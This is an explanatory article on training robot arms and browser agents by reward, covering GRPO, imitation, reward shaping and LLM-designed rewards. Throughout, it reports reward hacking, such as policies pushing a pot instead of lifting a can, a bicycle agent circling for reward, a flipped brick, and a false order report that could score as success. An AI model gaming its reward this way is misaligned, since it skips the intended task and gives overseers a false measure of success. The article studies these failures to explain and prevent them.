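# Training robots and web agents by reward: how tasks and open-ended research are scored, and what the agents learn instead

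## What does it mean to train a robot or a web agent by reward?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The basic theory is decades old, but its use on large neural networks that have already learned from images and text is newer. These networks move robot arms, operate websites through a browser, or search for information and write up what they find. Engineers train them by score because nobody can write down every correct movement or click in advance, but people can often tell afterwards whether the job got done. The score is only a stand-in for that judgement, so training can raise the score without getting the job done.

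For example, a robot arm at a table is told to put a cup on a shelf. A browser agent starts on a shop's home page and is told to find and order a replacement dishwasher part.

### Observe, act, score

The arm receives camera images, the written instruction and sometimes readings from its own joints. A good example of a browser agent is the system that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on live websites in *OpenWebRL*. At each step it receives a screenshot, the page's address, a list of open tabs and a short text message about what its last action changed.

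The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In both examples it is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions and samples one. A robot policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a model of images and text that engineers have extended to output movements, typically a target position for the hand and whether the gripper should be open or shut. Yang and colleagues' agent has 13 actions, among them clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs, plus one that ends the run and delivers the final answer. Each action changes the world, and the policy then receives the next observation. An *attempt* is one complete run, from the first observation to success, failure or time-out (also called an episode, trajectory or rollout).

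The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, it might be 1 if the cup ends up there and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues give a positive reward only if the agent kept to the required output format and an AI judge that reads the record of the attempt finds that it completed the task. Repeated format errors earn a negative reward, and everything else earns zero. Both rewards are *sparse*, meaning they score only the outcome. A *dense* reward also scores progress along the way, for instance with a bonus for grasping the cup. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks fixed rules, a model that watches video of the robot or, for a written research answer, a model that marks it against a list of criteria.

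Neither agent sees everything that matters. The gripper may block the camera's view of the cup, and the web page doesn't show the shop's stock records. The *state* is the full situation, and the *observation* is the part of it that reaches the agent. A task in which the two differ is *partially observable*, so the policy needs some kind of memory. Yang and colleagues gave their agent only the latest screenshot but kept all of its earlier written reasoning in the input. When they trained a version without that reasoning, success on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

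Since rewards can arrive at several steps, training needs one total per attempt. That total is the *return*, and what the algorithm tries to maximise is the return that the policy earns on average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is an attempt of T steps by that policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over many such attempts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the last of 30 steps contributes about 0.75. Some teams leave the discount out. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does so for robots that fold laundry and make espresso.

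If there is no discount and the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, J is the probability that the scorer marks an attempt as a success. Whether the cup is on the shelf affects J only through the score.

### From scores to a better policy

To work out how to change the policy, the algorithm needs something to compare a score with, because a return of 0.6 might be excellent for one task and poor for another. The *advantage* of an attempt or action is the return it earned minus the return expected. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

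Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets the comparison cheaply. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training language models on mathematics, and researchers have since carried it over to robots and browser agents. The current policy makes several attempts at the same task from the same start, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

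$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the arm tries the cup four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. Their average is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If the arm had succeeded three times out of four, each success would get about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. GRPO therefore gives an attempt more weight when its outcome is rarer in the group.

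The update then raises or lowers the probability of each action in each attempt according to the advantage. To limit how much one lucky group can change the policy, the algorithm takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and ignores any gain from moving that ratio outside a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. *DAPO* (2025), another project on language models, pointed out that this slows the learning of unusual actions. An action with a probability of 0.01 gains nothing from rising past 0.012, while an action already at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. *DAPO* raised the upper edge to 1.28, and Yang and colleagues use the same value. The original GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, but both *DAPO* and Yang and colleagues drop it.

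In the standard version, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the arm grasps the cup well, carries it across and drops it at the shelf, the update makes the good grasp less likely along with the drop. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for long robot tasks in *Temporal GRPO*. The hope is that the effect averages out over many attempts, since good grasps also occur in successful ones.

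Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so all four advantages are zero, the policy does not change, and the robot time is wasted. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy also stays the same if all four attempts succeed. Such groups are common. If the policy succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 10%, that is 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. At 1%, it is 96% of groups of four.

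Many systems throw these groups away and sample again, which wastes attempts. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prism-GRPO* that ordinary GRPO discarded 70% of the earliest batches of attempts on a simulated task in which a robot lifts a pot. The figure later settled at about 20%.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, instead trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the return from the current situation. The advantage is the actual result minus that prediction. PPO therefore does not need a group of attempts at the same task, but the second network is typically about as large as the policy and requires a similar amount of memory and computation.

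### Why most systems imitate first

The case where every attempt fails explains much about how engineers build these systems. An untrained arm moving at random will almost never put a cup on a shelf, so GRPO with a sparse reward would have no successes to learn from. Deng and colleagues state that both standard GRPO and their improved version fail if no attempt succeeds in any scene.

The usual remedy is to begin with *imitation*. Engineers collect demonstrations, such as recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control, and train the policy, without any reward, to predict what the demonstrator did at each moment. *VLA-OPD* (2026) describes this as the typical starting point for vision-language-action models. Amin and colleagues began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then added demonstrations of the particular job. Only then did they let the robot practise, with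 each attempt labelled a success or failure.

Imitation has two weaknesses that make later practice for reward worthwhile. First, small errors compound. A gripper that lands a centimetre off is soon in a position that no demonstration covered, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Second, a policy trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, and it copies their slowness and mistakes too. Practice for reward exposes the policy to its own errors and can favour solutions that no demonstrator showed.

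Before imitation or reinforcement learning, the small model behind Yang and colleagues' browser agent completed an average of 39.3% of tasks across three benchmarks of live websites. Imitating 412 successful attempts by a much larger model raised this to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.4%. On the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 percentage points when it followed imitation and 2.3 when it did not. This is consistent with a policy learning almost nothing from tasks it almost never completes, because in most groups of attempts at those tasks, every attempt fails.

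An agent that started by imitating 1,900 demonstrations ended up worse than one that started with 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation leaves a policy less able to change, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so either the quantity or the quality of the demonstrations could explain the difference.

A separate imitation stage isn't strictly necessary either. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites work in which language models learned to use software tools through reward, without demonstrations. However, those models had already been trained to predict human text, which is itself a form of imitation.

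### Proxies, reward hacking and plain failure

The *intended task* is what the designer or user wants done, whether or not the reward captures it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the reward uses in its place. If the intended task is to put a cup on a shelf, a proxy might be that the cup's centre is at shelf height, which a few lines of code can check. An arm that held the cup in mid-air at that height would earn full reward. If the judge read only the browser agent's closing message, a false report that the order had gone through might score as well as a real order.

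*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward without doing the intended task. A common example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and can earn that reward by shutting off its cameras. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats this example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, this essentially requires the proxy to be the true reward on a different scale, or one of the two rewards to be constant. An agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. But the result is about what some policy could do, and a hackable proxy may still produce a policy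 that performs well, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking by the result of training. The definition starts from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving, under which the proxy must correlate with the true reward. For example, average traffic speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This excludes rewards that never tracked the goal and policies that end up mediocre but no worse than the base policy. Because the test applies to a policy as a whole, it can miss occasional cheating. A robot arm that cheats in one attempt out of fifteen and does the task properly in the rest may well beat the base policy and pass, even though it earned reward on the cheating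 attempts without doing the task.

An arm that drops the cup through plain incompetence fails at the task and gets a reward of 0. With reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward without doing what the user wanted, so detecting it takes a second measurement that training does not optimise. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they replaced their usual judge with a weaker, off-the-shelf model. Rewards rose during training, but success on the separate benchmark was substantially lower than with the usual judge.

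Deng and colleagues found that some robot policies, instructed to lift a can and place it beside a pot, learned to leave the can where it was and push the pot towards it. This passed as success because the simulator checked only where the two objects ended up. Across five training runs with ordinary GRPO, the rate of such pushes ranged from 0.7% to 7.0%. It reached 20% in one run of a variant that uses the policy's own uncertainty to learn even from groups of attempts with identical outcomes.

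The trick seems to have begun as a mistake. When the can stood to the left of the pot, the policy sometimes reached for it with the right arm, as it had learned to do for other layouts, and hit the pot on the way. The simulator let the pot slide unrealistically far, the checker recorded a success, and the next update made the policy more likely to hit the pot again. On a real arm, the same hit moved the pot much less and often failed.

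## Why is the reward for a multi-step task hard to write?

To put a cup on a shelf, a robot arm has to reach the cup, grasp it, lift it, carry it and let go in the right place. A sparse reward, given only for the finished job, stays close to what the user wants and leaves the arm free to find its own method, but an untrained arm will almost never earn it.

Suppose that an arm moving at random gets through each stage one time in ten, whatever happened before. It then completes n stages with probability 0.1^n, which is 1 in 1,000 for three stages and 1 in 100,000 for five. If an attempt at all five takes 30 seconds, the arm would need about 35 days of continuous practice, on average, to put the cup on the shelf once. One in ten is a generous estimate for a random grasp. Even a policy that gets through each stage 90% of the time finishes a five-stage task in 59% of attempts and a 20-stage task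 in 12%.

A dense reward avoids this problem by adding bonuses for the earlier stages, which is known as *reward shaping*. Random movement then earns a little reward early on, and the policy can learn the stages one after another. But the algorithm maximises the sum of the bonuses and the final reward, and the policy with the highest sum may never put a cup on a shelf. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a warning from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

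### The bicycle and the brick

An early case is the simulated bicycle of Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The agent had to keep the bicycle upright and also steer it to a distant target. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, near where it had started. On one half of each circle it approached the target and earned reward, and on the other half it moved away at no cost. Circles of the right size are also very stable on a bicycle, so the agent was less likely to fall over. (Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the target, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled the starting point.)

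*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives 1 in total. With no time limit and no discount, the bicycle can repeat this until it has collected far more than 100.

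Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had nine joints, counting the fingers, and 7.5 seconds per attempt. It could learn to grasp a brick from a sparse reward, and it could learn to stack a brick that was already in its hand. When it had to do both, it learned nothing from the sparse reward.

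Popov and colleagues then added bonuses that the arm earned at every step, 0.25 while the brick was at least 3 cm above the table and 1 while the bricks were stacked. With these two bonuses, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. When it also got 0.125 for having its fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but still didn't learn to stack. It solved the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly with progress, up to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm moved the brick towards its place. The final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 tests from random starting positions.

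Several versions of the reward failed before one worked. With one version, the arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking. With another, it learned to flip the brick over, because the code for the grasping bonus measured the wrong point on the brick. If that point is on the underside, flipping the brick raises it without the arm having to pick the brick up. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the flipped brick as an example of an undesirable solution. It named badly designed shaping as one cause of such behaviour, and described an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles to hit the targets along the track instead of finishing the race.

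In a third failure, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping bonus stopped before the stacking reward began.

This problem differs from the bicycle's because stacking is the better policy even under the shaped reward. With the numbers that Popov and colleagues settled on, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step, even right next to its place, while a finished stack earns 1 per step. Ignoring the discount, holding the brick for all 150 steps earns at most 75, while stacking it after 50 steps earns 100 from the stack alone. But to learn this, the arm must first let go of the brick and briefly earn a lower reward, and a policy that improves through small changes may never do so.

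Popov and colleagues also found a way to train the arm with a sparse reward, given only for the finished stack. They started each attempt at a random point along the path that an already trained controller took to the solution. When an attempt starts near the end, only one or two stages remain, so the arm often succeeds by chance and can then learn from starts further back. All the training runs produced reliable policies within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. The method needs a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task, much as imitation needs demonstrations.

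### Bonuses that cancel out

A bonus for grasping a cup can cause the same trouble as the bonus for cycling towards the target. Let the arm earn 1 for each grasp and 5 for putting the cup on the shelf, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. If it grasps the cup at once and delivers it four steps later, its return is

$$1+0.95^4\times 5\approx 5.1$$

If it instead grasps the cup, releases it and grasps it again, with one grasp every two steps, its return is

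$$1+0.95^2+0.95^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.95^2}\approx 10.3$$

The best policy under this reward never delivers the cup. It is ahead by the 13th step, when the seventh grasp takes its total past 5.1. The designer could make delivery the better choice here by raising its reward to 12. But if the shelf were 20 steps away instead of four, that reward would have to be about 26.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a bonus must have to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

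$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back loses it again. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is 0 when the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the attempt starts and not on what the agent does. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

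Now let Φ be 1 while the arm holds the cup and 0 otherwise. Grasping earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. Releasing the cup one step later loses 1, but the discount reduces that loss to 0.95, so the loop earns 0 however often the arm repeats it. If the arm delivers the cup, it earns 0.95 for the grasp, loses 0.05 on each of three carrying steps and loses 1 when it lets go at the shelf. With the discount, these also add up to 0, and the arm keeps the reward for delivery.

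| Behaviour | Return with a bonus of 1 per grasp | Return with the potential-based bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp and release for ever | 10.3 | 0 |
| Grasp once, deliver four steps later | 5.1 | 4.1 |

If the software does not set the final potential to 0 when an attempt times out, an arm that is still holding the cup keeps part of the bonus even though it never delivered the cup.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows a particular task well may be able to use another kind of bonus, but has no general guarantee that the best policy will stay the same.

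A bonus that adds up to nothing can still help because of its timing. The arm receives 0.95 as soon as it grasps the cup, so an algorithm that learns from individual steps can reinforce the grasp before the arm has reached the shelf. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several algorithms, the bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the learner's first guess at each state's value. The bonus has no effect on standard GRPO, which scores an attempt by its total return. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus adds the same constant to each return, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

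Someone still has to choose Φ, and Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling point to the need for a well-defined potential as the method's limitation. The ideal potential of a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, but finding that out is most of what training is for. Designers therefore use rough estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. If t is a guess at the number of steps the task takes and n is the number of subgoals completed so far, their potential was

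$$\Phi(s)=-\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

so each flag raised it by a fifth of t. For this to work, the state must record which flags the agent has already collected. A robot in a kitchen would need comparable information about its cups and shelves, and Popov and colleagues noted that even locating two Lego bricks takes extra equipment outside a simulator. A badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still send the learner in the wrong direction for a long time.

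The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If that reward checks only whether the cup is at shelf height, holding the cup in mid-air earns the full reward, and no choice of Φ will change that.

Robot engineers have mostly used bonuses that lack the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler, direct bonuses, and studies of potential-based bonuses typically used grid worlds or systems with few moving parts.

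### What the reward leaves out

A reward can also go wrong because it leaves something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that has to carry a box across a room, where the quickest route knocks over a vase. Suppose the reward is 1 for delivering the box, the direct route takes 10 steps and the route around the vase takes 12. With γ = 0.95, the direct route earns about 0.60 and the careful one about 0.54. The best policy therefore breaks the vase, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

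The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things that nobody thought to list. Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the room from its initial state, but this would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. They suggest instead comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide which differences count and how much, since the robot can't move the box without changing something.

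The reward for a longer task is more likely to leave something out, because the agent can reach the same final state in more ways and damage more things on the way. A dense reward doesn't necessarily help, since its bonuses cover only the kinds of progress the designer thought of.

### Tuning rewards by hand

Engineers design dense rewards largely by trial and error. They write one, train a policy, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues describe this process as slow and brittle in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Booth and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that designers can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm and settings they tune it with, so the same reward may work badly with another algorithm on the same task. They also found that experts tend to judge each action on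 its own, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. In the cup example, 1 for a grasp looks modest next to 5 for a delivery, but repeated grasps can add up to more than a delivery.

Published rewards for self-driving cars have similar weaknesses. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple sanity checks and found flaws in nearly all the rewards they tested. At least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used shaping, often a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes. Keeping to the centre of one lane is usually good driving, but a car sometimes has to move over to get round a cyclist, and the penalty then discourages the safer choice.

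### Rewards written by language models

A reward for a simulated robot is usually a short piece of code that reads positions and speeds from the simulator and returns a number. In 2023, Ma and colleagues built Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write this code. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the language model proposes several rewards, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the best. The language model then revises the code using statistics on each component of the reward. On standard movement and manipulation tasks, the rewards written by Eureka and a successor matched or beat those written by human experts. The code also takes little compute to run in thousands of simulations at once, and an engineer can read it.

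Eureka's weakness is that its language model never sees the robot. The statistics may look much the same whether a humanoid pushes a package to its destination or throws it there. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka's policies sometimes threw the package when the instruction was to stay in contact with it and push.

Their own system, Reward Design Agent, adds a model that looks at images of the attempts. It works as follows:

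1. GPT-5 splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of components for the subtasks.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts by each policy.
3. GPT-5 looks at 20 images from an attempt, along with the reward values, and scores each subtask as failed, partly done or done, with an explanation.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 rewrites a subtask if its wording was too vague, then revises the reward code to deal with the failures it found.

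The system goes through five rounds of this. In one round on the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and pushed. GPT-5 gave half marks for the subtask of placing both hands on the box, and its feedback was that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for hand contact. It then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing without both hands in place earned little. Early in the search, the box was already reaching its destination reliably, but a separate judge rated the policy's agreement with the instruction at only 0.30 out of 1. By the end, the rating had risen to 0.68.

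The new contact score is itself a proxy, because the code measures how close each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face and never checks for touch. A hand hovering a centimetre behind that point would score almost as much as one pressed against it.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as stacking cubes and plugging in a charger, and on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. They compared it with Eureka, with the benchmarks' hand-written dense rewards and with a sparse reward for success. *Success* is the benchmark's automatic check of the outcome. *Alignment* is GPT-4.1's rating of how well each final policy followed the instruction, based on videos of the policy.

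| Source of the reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The sparse reward led to success every time on two of the twelve tabletop tasks, pushing a cube and pulling a cube, and almost never on the other ten, so its average is not typical of either group. An arm moving at random can plausibly push a cube to the right place by luck, but it won't insert a charger that way.

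On the tabletop tasks, the two automatic methods performed similarly. Reward Design Agent was the only one to plug in the charger, with a success rate of 0.67, while Eureka did better at stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Each task had only three training runs, so a gap between 0.67 and 1.00 could come from a single failed run.

The difference is clearer in the humanoid results, where Eureka succeeded slightly more often but Reward Design Agent followed the instructions better. To find out why, Lee and colleagues added parts of Reward Design Agent to Eureka one at a time, using the charger and package tasks. Adding the part that looks at the attempts raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Then adding the part that splits the instruction into subtasks raised alignment only to 0.84, but also improved success.

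The alignment ratings need some caution, however. On a basketball task, GPT-4.1 gave Reward Design Agent's policies a perfect 1.00, although they never succeeded by the benchmark's check. Without that task, the system's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, still above Eureka's 0.46. That lead is based on only three tasks, and on one of them, opening a door and walking through it, neither system ever succeeded. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge because GPT-5 had written the rewards, but both models come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes.

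Lee and colleagues report that in the basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from trying throws, much as the grasping bonus had kept Popov and colleagues' arm from letting go of its brick. The instructions given to GPT-5 call for steady progress and a large reward at the end, but they don't require potential-based bonuses, so the code is not guaranteed to keep the best policy the same.

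The search takes a lot of computing time because every candidate needs its own training run. One tabletop task took 20 to 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and one humanoid task took 240 to 360. Using fewer candidates saves time but gives worse results. In tests with one candidate per round instead of eight, success fell from 1.00 to 0.20. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search for reward code as a tree and draws on earlier designs to choose the next one, finds better rewards but still requires repeated training. All these systems also depend on a simulator that can report exactly where every object is, which a robot in a real kitchen has to work out from its cameras.

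## How are robots trained by reward to carry out real tasks?

A robot can practise in a simulator or on its own hardware. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLinf-VLA* that a simulator can run many copies of a task at once and put the objects back automatically after each attempt. Reward code can also read the exact position of every object from the simulator. But simulated objects don't slide, bend or reflect light quite as real ones do, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail with real objects.

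Practice on a physical robot avoids that mismatch, but it is slow and wears the machine, and somebody usually has to put the objects back after each attempt. Nothing automatically records whether the cup is on the shelf either, so a person has to label each attempt as a success or failure, or engineers have to build a detector for that task.

Engineers tried both routes before today's robot models existed. In 2018, OpenAI trained a human-like robotic hand in simulation to turn a block with its fingers. The company randomly varied the simulator's colours, lighting and friction in the hope that the real world would look like one more variation, a technique called *domain randomisation*. In the same year, Google's *QT-Opt* project trained real robot arms on hundreds of thousands of attempts to grasp objects from bins. Each policy learned a single skill. Most current projects start from a pretrained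 vision-language-action model, which can often do part of the job already, and use reward to make it faster and more reliable.

### Practising in simulation without forgetting the real world

Zang and colleagues trained one such model to 98.11% success across 130 simulated tasks, and another to 97.66% across 25. They measured both rates in simulation, so the figures don't show how well a physical arm would do.

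Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, tested on a real arm. They collected 20 to 50 human demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks and used a program to generate 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task from replays of the real ones. The model first imitated a mixture of both. It then practised for reward in the simulator while still imitating the real demonstrations, so that training minimised

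$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\text{real demonstrations})$$

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward. The second is the policy's error in predicting the human demonstrators' actions, weighted by β. Without the second term, training on simulated images can make the model lose some of what it learned from real ones.

Shi and colleagues tried this with two pretrained models, OpenVLA and π0.5. The table gives average success on the real arm.

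| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating real demonstrations only | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then practice for reward in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Training by reward raised success rates 24 and 20 percentage points above what imitation of the same data had achieved. The gains varied by task. With π0.5, success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 65%, but success at pushing the cube of a named colour rose only from 10% to 18%. The figures for single tasks are rough because Shi and colleagues tested one trained policy per condition, with only 20 attempts at each drawer task.

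The real demonstrations were essential. When Shi and colleagues removed them from both stages, π0.5 placed an object in a bowl in 6.3% of real attempts, down from 81.3% with the full method. With heavy domain randomisation of the table and background textures, but still no real data, it succeeded in 10.9%. However, their simulator was a rough copy of the real scene, and they cite other projects in which policies transferred directly to real robots after larger and more varied training in simulation.

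The simulated demonstrations also mattered. A policy that had imitated only real demonstrations learned almost nothing in more than three million steps of simulated practice. A physical arm taking ten actions a second would have needed about 83 hours to complete that many steps.

In this system, the reward comes from code that reads the simulator's state. For the drawer, the code rewards the arm for bringing its hand close to the handle and for how far the drawer is open, with a larger reward once the drawer is about 90% open. It has no term for how hard the arm pulls or whether it bumps the cabinet. The tests on the real arm didn't cover this either, because Shi and colleagues judged only whether the arm completed the task. The code also doesn't check whether the simulated physics is realistic, which is how the robots described earlier earned reward by hitting a pot that slid farther than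 it should have.

### RECAP: learning from attempts on the job

Amin and colleagues, whose robots fold laundry and make espresso, took the physical route. They call their method RECAP, and it works as follows:

1. A *value network* learns from a large, varied collection of human demonstrations to predict how many steps remain until a task is finished.
2. Its predictions show which movements in the demonstrations brought the finish closer than expected. The robot policy then trains on all the demonstrations, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input for each movement. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, because it uses stored data and the robot doesn't act.
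3. For a particular job, such as assembling boxes, the policy imitates demonstrations of that job, all marked positive.
4. The robot attempts the job. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
5. The value network and the policy train again on everything collected for the job so far. Both restart from their pretrained versions, because training on top of the previous round's result can make them drift.
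6. Engineers repeat steps 4 and 5 if necessary. At work, the policy always receives the words "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of movement that those words accompanied in training.

The reward at step t of an attempt that lasts T steps is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

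where C_fail is a large number. The robot loses 1 for every step it takes, so a quick success scores better than a slow one, and any failure scores badly.

For example, suppose the value network predicts from a view of a half-folded shirt that the robot needs 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 200. The robot has spent 50 steps and come 100 steps closer to the end, so the advantage of that stretch is −50 − 200 + 300 = +50. If the robot had crumpled the shirt instead and the prediction had risen to 330, the advantage would have been −50 − 330 + 300 = −80. Amin and colleagues show a real case in which the left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt before the robot recovered and finished. The value network marked the swing as a mistake even though the attempt succeeded, whereas standard GRPO would have given every movement in that attempt the same credit.

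RECAP puts the advantage into words because PPO and GRPO, which use the number directly, need to know how probable the policy considered each movement. This model generates movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes that probability hard to calculate. On a laundry task, Amin and colleagues trained a version of PPO on the same data. They had to restrict it to very small updates to keep it stable, and it fell far short of RECAP. A method that imitates the better movements more strongly also fell far short, and it produced slow policies.

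They mark the expert's corrections as positive whatever the value network predicts, although they acknowledge that experts don't always act optimally and that taking over can itself disrupt an attempt.

#### What RECAP achieved

Each task takes two robot arms 5 to 15 minutes. Final success rates were above 90% on all but the most varied laundry task. Amin and colleagues also report *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a policy trained only through pretraining and demonstrations of the task.

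On T-shirts and shorts, the policy already succeeded nearly every time before it practised, so the main gain was in speed. Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections, raised throughput by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert on hand, which is at most 160 robot-hours given the ten-minute limit per attempt. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. The final policy folded and labelled the box within the time limit in about 90% of attempts, and most of its failures came from running out of time.

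#### What the labels cover

Human annotators decide whether an attempt succeeded, and a step counter supplies the time penalty. The criteria for laundry include the quality of the fold and where the robot puts the garment, and those for boxes include damage and whether the stack is stable. But annotators give only a single yes or no, so a neat fold gets no more reward than one that barely passes, and the robot isn't penalized for pulling hard on the cardboard if no damage shows. The reported success rates also rely on human judgement, so if annotators tend to overlook a flaw, both the reward and the test result could be too high.

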